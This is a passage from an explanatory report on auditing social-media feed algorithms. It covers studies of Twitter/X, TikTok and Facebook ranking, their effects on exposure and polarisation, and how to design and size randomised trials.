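The measured ratio is 26 ÷ 18, or 1.44. This assumes that the labeller makes the same kinds of mistake in both feeds. If it mislabels sarcasm as hostility and the ranked feed contains more sarcasm, the ratio could show amplification where there is none.

Milli and colleagues had participants label the tweets in their own feeds, then had the language model GPT-4 label the same tweets. Participants understand context but may judge their own side leniently. GPT-4 couldn't see the pictures or the linked pages. Because the two sets of labels have different weaknesses, it is reassuring that they gave qualitatively similar results.

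An auditor also has to decide whether to label posts or accounts. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Milli's data by account. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones to balance the sample, then classified accounts by which side followed them. Right-leaning accounts gained more exposure from the ranked feed than left-leaning or neutral ones, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification and attention from Musk. Accounts that posted agitating material gained exposure, as did accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted.

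Ranking still had a political effect, since right-leaning accounts got the extra exposure. The controls suggest that the scoring rule more likely caused this by rewarding agitation than by favouring a party.

Musk's account reached 94 of the 376 participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one, 1.9 times as many. During the study, the news site Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which he denied.

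### Comparing Twitter's feed with what users said they wanted

Milli's study also tested whether the ranked feed showed people what they wanted. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed and hid the page so that the participant couldn't read them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The study collected 1,730 usable responses, with some people taking part more than once.

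| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
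| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

The SD here is the standard deviation of users' average scores in the chronological feed. The 0.47 SD rise in anger was an increase of only 0.2 points, from an average of 0.35 to 0.55, on a five-step scale that starts at 0 for "not at all". Most tweets in both feeds weren't very angry.

The researchers scored answers to the question about wanting to see such tweets as −1 for "no", 0 for "indifferent" and 1 for "yes". The average was 0.51 for the chronological feed and 0.53 for the ranked one, a difference equivalent to one tweet in 50 moving from "indifferent" to "yes". For political tweets, the average was lower in the ranked feed, at 0.47 compared with 0.52 in the chronological one. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to whether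 people wanted the political tweets it showed them.

The researchers then built an alternative feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about twenty. Its tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's ranked feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer tweets by the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' views of the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

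Tweets from the reader's political opponents made up 16% of political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed, compared with 11% in the chronological one. The share from the reader's own side was only slightly higher in the ranked feed, at 50% compared with 48%. A feed based on what people say they want could therefore show them less anger but also less from the other side.

That trade-off may be avoidable. When people wanted two tweets equally and the researchers chose the less hostile one, hostility fell a lot and people did not see more tweets from their own side. The researchers also had few tweets to choose from, since Twitter had picked about half of the twenty for engagement. A platform with hundreds of candidates might find polite posts from the other side that people would welcome.

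### Comparing X's feed with users' values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024 about what they cared about in general, covering 19 basic values such as tradition, caring and tolerance. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds, and a language model labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then measured which values made a post more likely to appear in "For You", using posts from accounts the person followed as the baseline.

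They compared these results with each person's own ranking of the values. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

| What the researchers compared with users' values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts that X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
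| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, but X tended to favour the posts that matched them less. It amplified posts expressing values such as conformity and tradition, and reduced the prominence of those expressing caring and concern for others. The mismatch was slight for Republicans, and in a second study the correlation between their values and those X amplified was slightly positive, at 0.04. For Democrats, the correlation was clearly negative in both studies, at −0.20 in the second.

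Epstein and colleagues suspect replies explain the pattern. When a Democrat argues with a post she dislikes, X's model learns that she replies to such posts and shows her more of them. This is plausible because X's 2023 code weighted replies heavily, but the evidence on replies is limited. The researchers had values labels for only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of these, the share reported for engagement overall, there were about 65. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

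In the study, people's likes and reposts matched their values quite well. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university article about the study, overstates the findings when it says people engage more with content they disagree with.

X may also have changed the ranking since then. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that angry replies had been causing people to see more ragebait (posts designed to provoke). He said that in July 2026 X gave the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X's August code raises that weight from 5 to 20, which adds 15 but only quadruples it. Outsiders would need to record feeds again to check the drop in ragebait, which Bier claimed in a post on X.

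### What the two studies say about the claim

Neither study treats a click or a reply as proof that someone wanted a post, so both avoid a circular test. Milli's is more direct because participants answered questions about the tweets themselves. By that measure, the claim that Twitter's ranking showed people more of what they wanted than the chronological feed did was barely true overall and false for political tweets.

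The negative correlation in Epstein's study shows that X favoured posts expressing values its users ranked lower, but not that users would rather have missed those posts. A user who cares deeply about nature may still want to read a mining company's announcement, if only to oppose it.

People may also want things from a whole feed that they wouldn't ask of a single post. For example, someone might answer "no" to each of five posts by political opponents and still object to a feed with no posts from them. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) considered the balance and diversity of a whole news feed, and distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that deserve priority.

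Another test is to let people build their own feed and see how far it differs from the platform's. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set a weight for each value. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, their feeds reflected what they had asked for and differed substantially from engagement-based ones.

### Artificial accounts on TikTok

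TikTok's "For You" feed comes almost entirely from recommendations, so auditors have no natural chronological baseline. Instead, they train artificial accounts with different interests and compare what each receives. This measures how recommendations differ between accounts, but not the amplification ratio above.

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) audited TikTok's recommendations from 30 April to 11 November 2024. Each week they set up 21 new accounts on separate phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos from Democratic or Republican channels. After a day's pause, each spent six days watching what TikTok recommended. The researchers kept 323 of the 567 runs, and those 323 included more than 280,000 recommendations.

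Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, and this content was mostly attacks. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos recommended to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those recommended to Republican accounts.

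The researchers checked whether popularity could explain the skew. They built 48 models that chose videos using only public figures such as likes, comments and follower counts, and none produced a skew as large as TikTok's. But TikTok doesn't publish how long people watch each video, and there may have been more Republican material to recommend. Eight of the twelve Democratic training channels also belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok's recommendations may partly reflect that difference in style.

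The other large audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (March 2026), tested whether TikTok steers people towards divisive topics. Branislav Pecher and colleagues ran 68 accounts that appeared to be in the United States. The topics were US politics, vaccination, climate change and the flat-earth conspiracy, with cooking as a neutral comparison. Each account watched about 25 videos on its topic, then used the "For You" feed for up to an hour a day. It watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched its interests and skipped the rest.

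When accounts started with both cooking and a divisive topic, their feeds became almost entirely cooking. Results varied widely for the 32 accounts that started with only a divisive topic. Each figure below covers eight accounts over 15 days.

| Starting topic | Videos on that topic |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Political content quickly filled most of the feed and continued to do so, while climate change content almost disappeared. Accounts that started with one political side's content mostly kept getting that side, and the balance between the sides didn't change over time.

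The results for the other three topics are harder to interpret. The accounts also liked and bookmarked every cooking video they saw, which helped train TikTok to favour cooking videos. A real person worried about vaccines might not do this. TikTok may suppress risky topics, but measuring how much would require a test in which the accounts ignored cooking.

Four more accounts watched videos from both political sides in January 2026. On a scale from 1 (all right-leaning) to −1 (all left-leaning), their political recommendations moved from about −0.7 to −0.8, which would mean the left-leaning share rose from 85% to 90%. This seems to contradict the 2024 audit, but the accounts behaved differently and the news had changed. With a Republican president in office, more people may have been posting videos against the right.

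### How artificial accounts mislead

How an artificial account responds to a video affects the next recommendation. The accounts in Ibrahim's 2024 audit watched each recommended video for up to ten seconds, whatever it was about, so that audit mostly shows how TikTok responds to an initial interest. In Pecher's later audit, the accounts kept rewarding videos they "liked", which shows what happens when a user keeps reinforcing an interest.

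KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), a technical report from the institute behind Pecher's study, explains that the software must transcribe and label a video to determine whether to skip it. Many clips last 10 to 15 seconds, so if labelling takes more than a few seconds, TikTok may register the extra viewing time as interest.

New accounts also have no friends or history, and TikTok may test a wider range of videos on them. Auditors often run them in a computer's browser, as Pecher's team did, although most people use TikTok on a phone. Platforms also try to detect and suspend these accounts.

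The deeper problem is separating the recommender's effect from what a person would have chosen anyway. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed this for YouTube in 2024 with "counterfactual bots", a design that Efstratiou and colleagues describe. The bots run in pairs, in which one behaves like a real user and the other follows recommendations at random. The difference between the two estimates what the recommender adds beyond the user's own preferences.

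Suppose 30 of the real user's last 100 videos were partisan, and the first bot watches the same 100. If the second bot ends up with 20 partisan videos, the recommender favoured less partisan material than the user chose. If it ends up with 40, the recommender added 10. An audit with only the second bot couldn't show whether the recommender raised or lowered the number, because it would have no measure of what the user would have watched.

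The bot follows recommendations by picking videos at random, which nobody does. But the design starts from real viewing habits, so it is much more informative than an account that watches only politics.

### Checks that make a result credible

Two identical accounts can get different feeds by chance. If one receives 40% political videos and its twin 48%, an 8-point gap between a left-wing and a right-wing account could also be due to chance. Auditors should run several accounts of each type and count each account, rather than each video, as one observation. Pecher and colleagues ran four mixed accounts for nine days, which is a small sample, yet they report a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²² for the left-leaning tilt in those accounts. A p-value that small can only come from counting repeated measurements of the same accounts as separate observations.

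Ibrahim's team ran control accounts in Georgia that had watched no political videos beforehand. Both the Democratic and Republican accounts received more content from their own side than the controls did, so the training had worked. The team had no controls in New York or Texas because running more phones would have increased the risk of detection.

Three students checked the labels that Ibrahim's language models had given to 500 transcripts. Only 22.8% of the unique videos had transcripts, so the team also checked a sample of the videos without them. Pecher's team tested its model on 350 videos, and the model judged stance correctly in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the topic. But the team had found those videos by searching for clear examples, and videos in a real feed may be harder to classify. It is better to test labels on a random sample of the videos the accounts saw.

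Every recording of a feed should include the date, time and app version. Milli's team recorded feeds a month before Twitter published its code, so other researchers can reasonably compare the two. Epstein's recordings date from nearly two years before X's August 2026 weights, so they can't show what those weights do.

Auditors who study real users should also check how participants compare with the platform's users. Milli's participants were younger than the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% against 43%). Clément Henin, a researcher quoted by AlgorithmWatch, prefers donated data because he thinks only enthusiasts install auditing extensions. Data donors are volunteers too, so auditors should make the same comparison for them.

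All these checks concern what people see. Ibrahim and colleagues say they didn't measure whether the skew changed anyone's feelings about the other party. Milli's participants did report feeling worse about the other side, but they answered immediately after reading each tweet. That reaction might fade within the hour or build up over months of similar posts. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people different feeds and, weeks later, ask how they feel about the other side.

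## Testing whether the feed changes political attitudes

Comparing people who use a ranked feed with people who use a chronological one doesn't show whether the ranking makes them dislike the other party more, because the two groups differ in other ways. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) surveyed American X users in 2023 for *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. They found that 63% of those who already used the chronological feed had a college education, compared with 56% of those who used the ranked one. Users of the chronological feed were also older and used X more often. An auditor can adjust for age and education, but not for traits that nobody measured, such as how much someone enjoys arguing.

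Random assignment solves this problem. If researchers assign feeds by coin toss, the two groups will on average be alike in everything else, including traits nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed caused the difference.

Researchers should compare people by the feed they were assigned, even if some of them switched back. The people who abandon a feed may be the ones it annoyed most, so leaving them out could make the feed seem less annoying than it is. For the same reason, they should check whether more people dropped out of the study in one group than in the other.

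### Choosing the outcomes

The researchers should decide what to measure before the trial starts. These are four common choices, with example questions.

| Outcome | Example question | What a change would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer gap | How warmly do you feel towards Democrats and towards Republicans, from 0 to 100? | People like the other side more or less, relative to their own |
| Social distance | How would you feel if your child married a supporter of the other party? | Political dislike is affecting personal relationships more or less |
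| Issue views | Which of these policy areas matter most? | Opinions have moved left or right |
| Partisanship | Do you think of yourself as a Democrat, a Republican or neither? | People have changed their political identity |

A feed can affect one of these without affecting the others. It can also move everyone's issue views in the same direction, which leaves the two sides as far apart as before. To detect ideological polarisation, researchers need to report the change on each side separately.

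A feed's content is easy to confuse with its effect on people. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) is a trial on Bluesky that compared three feeds built by the researchers. Their plan listed the amount of emotional and moralised political content in each feed as a main outcome. One referee objected that this was closer to a check that the feeds worked as designed.

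The Bluesky researchers also asked people what they believed about others. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that those who got the engagement-based feed overestimated the animosity between parties. However, someone can overestimate that animosity without feeling it themselves.

Measuring many outcomes increases the risk of a false positive. If a feed has no effect and researchers test eight unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The usual protections are to name one main outcome in a public plan, combine related questions into an index, or adjust the p-values for the number of tests.

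### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest effect the researchers want to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists.

For d = 0.03, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.0009, or about 17,400 people per group. The number is this large mostly because people's feelings about the parties already vary so much. If the researchers also ask the same question before the trial, they can adjust for each person's starting point. When the answers before and after the trial have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, it multiplies the number by 0.36, to about 6,300 per group.

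The researchers must also allow for dropouts. If 22% of participants don't answer the final survey, as in Gauthier's trial, each group would need to start with about 8,100 people.

An effect of 0.03 SD is a realistic target for a field experiment. A referee on the Bluesky trial pointed out that field experiments usually find effects much smaller than the 0.10 SD the team had planned for, citing an earlier study of 17,635 people that found effects on affective polarisation of 0.03 to 0.06 SD. The team planned for 1,600 people in three groups and recruited 2,000, according to Northwestern University (2026).

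A trial that finds no significant effect still rules out large effects. This table assumes that the researchers adjust for participants' baseline answers, which have a correlation of 0.8 with their final answers.

| People per group | Smallest effect the trial would detect 80% of the time | Effects still possible if the estimate is exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.11 SD | −0.07 to 0.07 SD |
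| 1,000 | 0.08 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 SD |
| 6,300 | 0.03 SD | −0.02 to 0.02 SD |
| 17,400 | 0.02 SD | −0.01 to 0.01 SD |

The last column is a 95% confidence interval. Suppose the thermometer gap has an SD of 30 points and a trial with 500 people per group finds no difference. The interval excludes a change of 6 points (0.2 SD) but includes a change of 2 points, which is more than three years' growth in the average American gap at 0.6 points a year. Readers can't tell this from "no significant effect" alone, so an auditor should always ask for the interval.

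### The 2020 trials on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns both platforms, ran several large trials with outside academics around the 2020 US presidential election. The company recruited people through invitations at the top of their feeds. In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Iyer (2023) reports that Facebook advertised the research to 14.6 million users and that 193,880, or 1.3%, agreed to take part. Participants answered up to five surveys and shared data about their activity.

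Guess and colleagues' three-month trial of the chronological feed included more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users, according to the journalist Mathew Ingram. The chronological feed differed a lot from the ranked one, especially on Facebook:

| Facebook | Chronological feed compared with ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Political content | Up 15.2% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | Up 68.8% |
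| Uncivil posts | Down 43% |
| Share of posts from like-minded sources | 48.1%, compared with 53.7% |
| Share of posts from opposing sources | 18.7%, compared with 20.7% |

The figures in the first three rows come from the research team's own summary, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). According to the summary, people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average monthly user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which is about a fifth less time than the ranked-feed group.

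Yet the researchers found no significant effect on affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Some of the changes might have cancelled each other out, since people saw less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy content. People in the chronological group also spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, according to Iyer, so they replaced some of their time on one ranked feed with time on others.

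In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the ranked feed but demoted posts from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side. Facebook's software estimated users' politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Sources scoring 0.4 or below counted as liberal, and those scoring 0.6 or above counted as conservative. The researchers chose the strongest demotion that wouldn't leave some people with almost empty feeds. The trial included 23,377 people and ran from 24 September to 23 December.

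| Source of the posts people saw | Normal feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| User's own side | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

On a typical day, people with the changed feed saw 92 posts from their own side instead of 143. The share of uncivil posts fell slightly, from 3.15% to 2.81%. People with the changed feed were more likely than those with the normal feed to respond to the posts they did see from their own side.

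None of the eight attitudes the researchers had registered in advance changed significantly. These included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and beliefs about election misconduct. The researchers also looked for effects in subgroups, such as strong partisans or people less familiar with digital technology, but none of their 272 estimates was significant after they adjusted for the number of tests.

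According to the paper, the trial can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight outcomes. With an SD of 30 points, 0.12 SD would be 3.6 points on the thermometer gap, or six years' growth in that gap, which is a weak guarantee. But the 0.12 SD limit has to cover the least precise outcome, a measure of voting and candidate preferences. For affective polarisation, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was 0.019 SD, or about 0.6 points. This is much stronger evidence that showing people fewer posts from their own side for three months did little to their feelings about the parties.

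Two other trials from the project also found no detectable effect on polarisation. In one, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut the political news in them by more than half and left people knowing less about the news. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes the other, in which some of the 62,831 participants across the two platforms saw no political advertisements for six weeks before the election.

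### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Bagchi and colleagues criticised the chronological feed trial because Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the trial. If those changes made the ranked feed calmer, it would have differed less from the chronological feed than usual, and any effect on political attitudes, including polarisation, would have been harder to find.

The public has descriptions of only 12 of the 63 measures, from a leaked memo by investigators for the congressional committee on the attack on the US Capitol. Dean Jackson, who helped write the memo, summarises them in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024). Some used what Facebook called proportional demotion. For example, if the software classified a post as hate speech or incitement with 70% confidence, it cut the post's distribution by 70%. Facebook switched these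 measures off in early December. It had already stopped demoting posts with voter-fraud keywords on 30 November.

Nyhan and colleagues surveyed people on 4–18 November and again on 9–23 December. The measures against hate speech and voter fraud claims were off by the last survey, although others may still have been running. Researchers could compare the November and December answers as a partial check, but they couldn't treat December as normal because people's feelings might still reflect what they had seen in November.

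The criticism affects the two trials differently. In the chronological feed trial, the measures could have changed the ranked feed much more than the chronological one. In Nyhan's trial, both groups had ranked feeds, so the measures probably affected both. Even so, that trial measured the effect of like-minded posts only in an unusually moderated feed.

*Science*, which published the chronological feed study, said in an editorial that the emergency measures may have affected the study's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The authors stand by their methods and results. Jackson reports that they say they had warned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. The original paper also acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*,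 a later critique, responds that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

The defence is sound but incomplete. Random assignment still makes the comparison valid for the feeds people had that autumn. But before applying the result to Facebook's ordinary feed, readers needed to know that its ranking system changed during the trial, and they couldn't learn that from a general acknowledgement that ranking systems differ.

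Critics also question Meta's role. Under the agreement, the company could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not block publication. The academics had the final say over the text and took no money from Meta. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe it, nevertheless concluded that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", as Iyer reports. Wagner also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

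Nyhan's team also depended on Meta's software to decide which sources were like-minded. The team published checks of how well the software worked, but an outsider would still struggle to repeat the classification from scratch. Bagchi and colleagues raise a more serious possibility, that a company could change its algorithm to improve its image because it knows researchers are watching. They don't show that Meta did this, and the company had an obvious reason to act against false claims of election fraud.

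### Switching X's ranked feed on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their trial without X's help. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers paid people to use one of them.

The researchers recruited participants through the polling company YouGov, accepting only Americans who used X at least several times a month. The 6,043 who completed the first survey had an equal chance of being assigned the chronological or the ranked feed, whichever they had used before. About seven weeks later, 4,965 completed the second survey. Of these, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the ranked one. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

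This created two experiments. Among people who started with the chronological feed, comparing those told to switch to the ranked feed with those told to keep the chronological one shows the effect of turning ranking on. The same comparison among people who started with the ranked feed shows the effect of turning it off. Combining the two groups would have hidden any difference between these effects.

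| Outcome | Switching on, in percentage points | 95% interval | Switching off, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
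| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. The intervals are wide, so the shift in priorities could be from under one point to almost nine. To reduce the risk of a false positive, the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. Switching the ranking on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

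Feelings about the parties did not change. On an index combining partisanship and affective polarisation, switching on had an effect of −0.004 SD and switching off an effect of 0.002 SD. The published p-values imply that both 95% intervals lie within about 0.04 SD of zero. These intervals rule out a large effect over seven weeks, but an effect of 0.03 SD would still fit the results for switching on. The researchers did not formally calculate a sample size in advance because their budget determined how many people they could pay.

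The shift to the right could still have increased ideological polarisation, because it seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. If so, the two sides moved further apart on these issues even though they didn't like each other any less. The researchers caution that the sample was too small to test differences between these groups reliably.

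Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one. The share of liberal posts differed less, at 32% and 33%. The ranked feed also had more posts by political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5% in the chronological feed) and fewer by news outlets (11.3%, compared with 26.7%).

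The ranked feed also changed whom people followed. Among the 2,387 participants who shared their account names, those who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists (by 0.18 SD) but not liberal accounts. Switching the ranking off did not significantly change the kinds of account people followed.

These new connections also affected the chronological feed. By the end of the trial, the share of posts by conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who had never switched. This estimate comes from a small number of people, and its interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points, but it shows how a ranked feed could keep influencing what people see after they turn it off.

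### Why "switching it off did nothing" doesn't clear the feed

A hypothetical user scores 50 on a 100-point scale of conservatism on some issue. She starts using a ranked feed, where she discovers several activists. She follows them, and her score rises to 53. A year later, researchers switch her to a chronological feed. She still sees the activists' posts because she follows them, and her score stays at 53.

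The researchers compare her with a similar user who kept the ranked feed and also scores 53. They find no difference and might conclude that the feed had no influence. If they had compared her with someone who had never used the ranked feed, they would have found a 3-point difference. The trial in this example shows that a few months without ranking don't undo the change, but it can't show whether ranking caused it.

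The results on X fit this pattern. If switching the feed off reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined index of issue views should have fallen by about 0.12 SD. It rose by 0.017 SD, and the p-value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a full reversal. The asymmetry is therefore unlikely to be just a matter of one result being statistically significant and the other not.

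The asymmetry might also reflect differences between the groups. Everyone in the switching-on comparison had been using the chronological feed, so most of them had opted out of X's default. People who like to control what they see might react differently to a ranked feed. The researchers reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other measured characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits could still explain part of it.

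The trial also never turned the ranked feed on and then off again for the same people. The evidence that its effects last comes from the accounts people followed and from comparing two different sets of users. A stronger test would move people from the chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks, then return half of them to the chronological feed and survey everyone again later. If the effects last because of the accounts people followed, those who went back should keep most of their new views. Asking some of them to unfollow the accounts they had added would test this explanation more directly.

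Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could help explain the results on Facebook and Instagram, where nearly everyone had used ranked feeds for years. They note that studies in which people left Facebook did find some political effects. In one from 2018, quitting reduced political polarisation. People who leave a platform lose the accounts they follow as well as the ranking, but they also lose everything else on it, so these studies can't establish that the followed accounts were responsible.

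The argument is weaker for affective polarisation. On X, even switching the ranking on didn't change how people felt about the parties, so there was no effect that a test of switching it off could have missed. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) gives the researchers' view that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while deeper political identities may need much longer than a few weeks to change. That view is reasonable, but the trial doesn't test it.

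The trial does not show that ranked feeds generally push people to the right. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the ranking promotes whatever is most engaging, which in this case was conservative content. The most engaging content might be different in another country or year.

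### What trials of individuals miss

In all these trials, researchers changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of users. Iyer notes that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. If those friends had seen a hostile story in their ranked feeds and posted about it, their posts would have appeared in the chronological feed too.

Politicians and publishers wouldn't change how they write for so few people either. A party that posts attacks because the ranking rewards them would keep doing so during the trial, and both groups would see the attacks. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* makes this point about the trial by Guess and colleagues, which couldn't measure how ranking influences what people produce. The European parties that complained to Facebook in 2019 were describing this influence.

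One way to measure such effects is to assign whole communities, so that most of the people a user interacts with get the same feed. This takes far more participants, because people in one community resemble each other and each adds less new information. The required number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people per community and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same one. With 1,000 people per community and a correlation of just 0.01, the factor is about 11. The 17,400 people per group in the earlier example become about 190,000, spread over some 190 communities. Only a platform could realistically run such a trial, and national politicians might still not adapt to it.

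The effects of years of exposure are even harder to study. A rise in the thermometer gap of 0.6 points a year is 0.15 points in three months, or 0.005 SD if the SD is 30. Even if ranked feeds caused the entire rise, and removing them stopped it immediately without undoing any past increase, a three-month trial would have to detect an effect of only 0.005 SD. With the baseline adjustment, that would still take about 226,000 people per group. The null results from 2020 are therefore good evidence that changing the feed doesn't quickly reduce polarisation, but they provide little evidence about whether ranked feeds increase it slowly over years.

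Nyhan and colleagues recommend longer experiments and studies of new users for this reason. They found no sign that their results varied with how long people had been on Facebook. This is some evidence against the idea that years of use had made people resistant to change, but everyone in the trial had lived in a country where Facebook was widely used.

These trials also can't show which part of the platform's objective was responsible. When people on X switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one, they saw posts from strangers, more entertainment and less news, all in a different order. The reply weight might have caused the conservative shift by favouring activists who start arguments. The candidate stage might also have supplied more conservative posts, or people might have changed their minds because they saw fewer news reports.

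To test the effect of the reply weight, a platform would change only that weight for a random group of users and keep the candidates, models and filters the same. X could do this with its own experiment system. Outsiders can't change X's weights, but they can re-order the posts after X sends them to the user's browser.

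## Testing whether a different objective reduces polarisation

A browser extension lets researchers give real users a feed with a different objective without asking the platform's permission. The researchers can then compare these users with others whose feeds are unchanged.

### How an extension re-orders a feed

1. The user opens X, and the extension intercepts the posts that X sends to the browser.
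2. The extension forwards the text of the posts to the researchers' server.
3. Software on the server, often a language model, scores each post by the new rule.
4. The server returns the posts in their new order, and the browser displays them like any other feed.

Stray and colleagues used this method in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition that invited researchers to design better feeds. One of their rules gives each post the score

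S = C − ½D − ½T

C averages six constructive qualities, such as reasoning, compassion and curiosity. D averages types of divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage. T averages toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. In this invented example, post A is a voter's story about a hospital bill, and post B is a well-argued article that calls the other party's supporters frauds.

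| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive qualities (C) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Divisive rhetoric (D) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Toxicity (T) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Score if only C counts | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score with the full rule | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Post B ranks first if the rule only rewards constructive qualities, but post A ranks first if the rule also penalises hostility. Stray and colleagues tested both versions, and each moved posts by an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

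The comparison group needs the extension too, because sending posts to a server slows the feed down. In the Challenge, the comparison group's posts went to the same server and came back in their original order. The server waited half a second before replying to anyone, so neither group's feed was slower than the other's. The researchers also introduced the delay gradually over each person's first two weeks, so that people wouldn't notice a sudden change and uninstall the extension.

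When researchers use a browser extension to re-rank the items a platform has selected, they know exactly what they changed. If attitudes then differ between the treatment and control groups, the researchers can attribute the difference to the new ranking rule. A trial that switches ranking off can't show which part of the ranking mattered.

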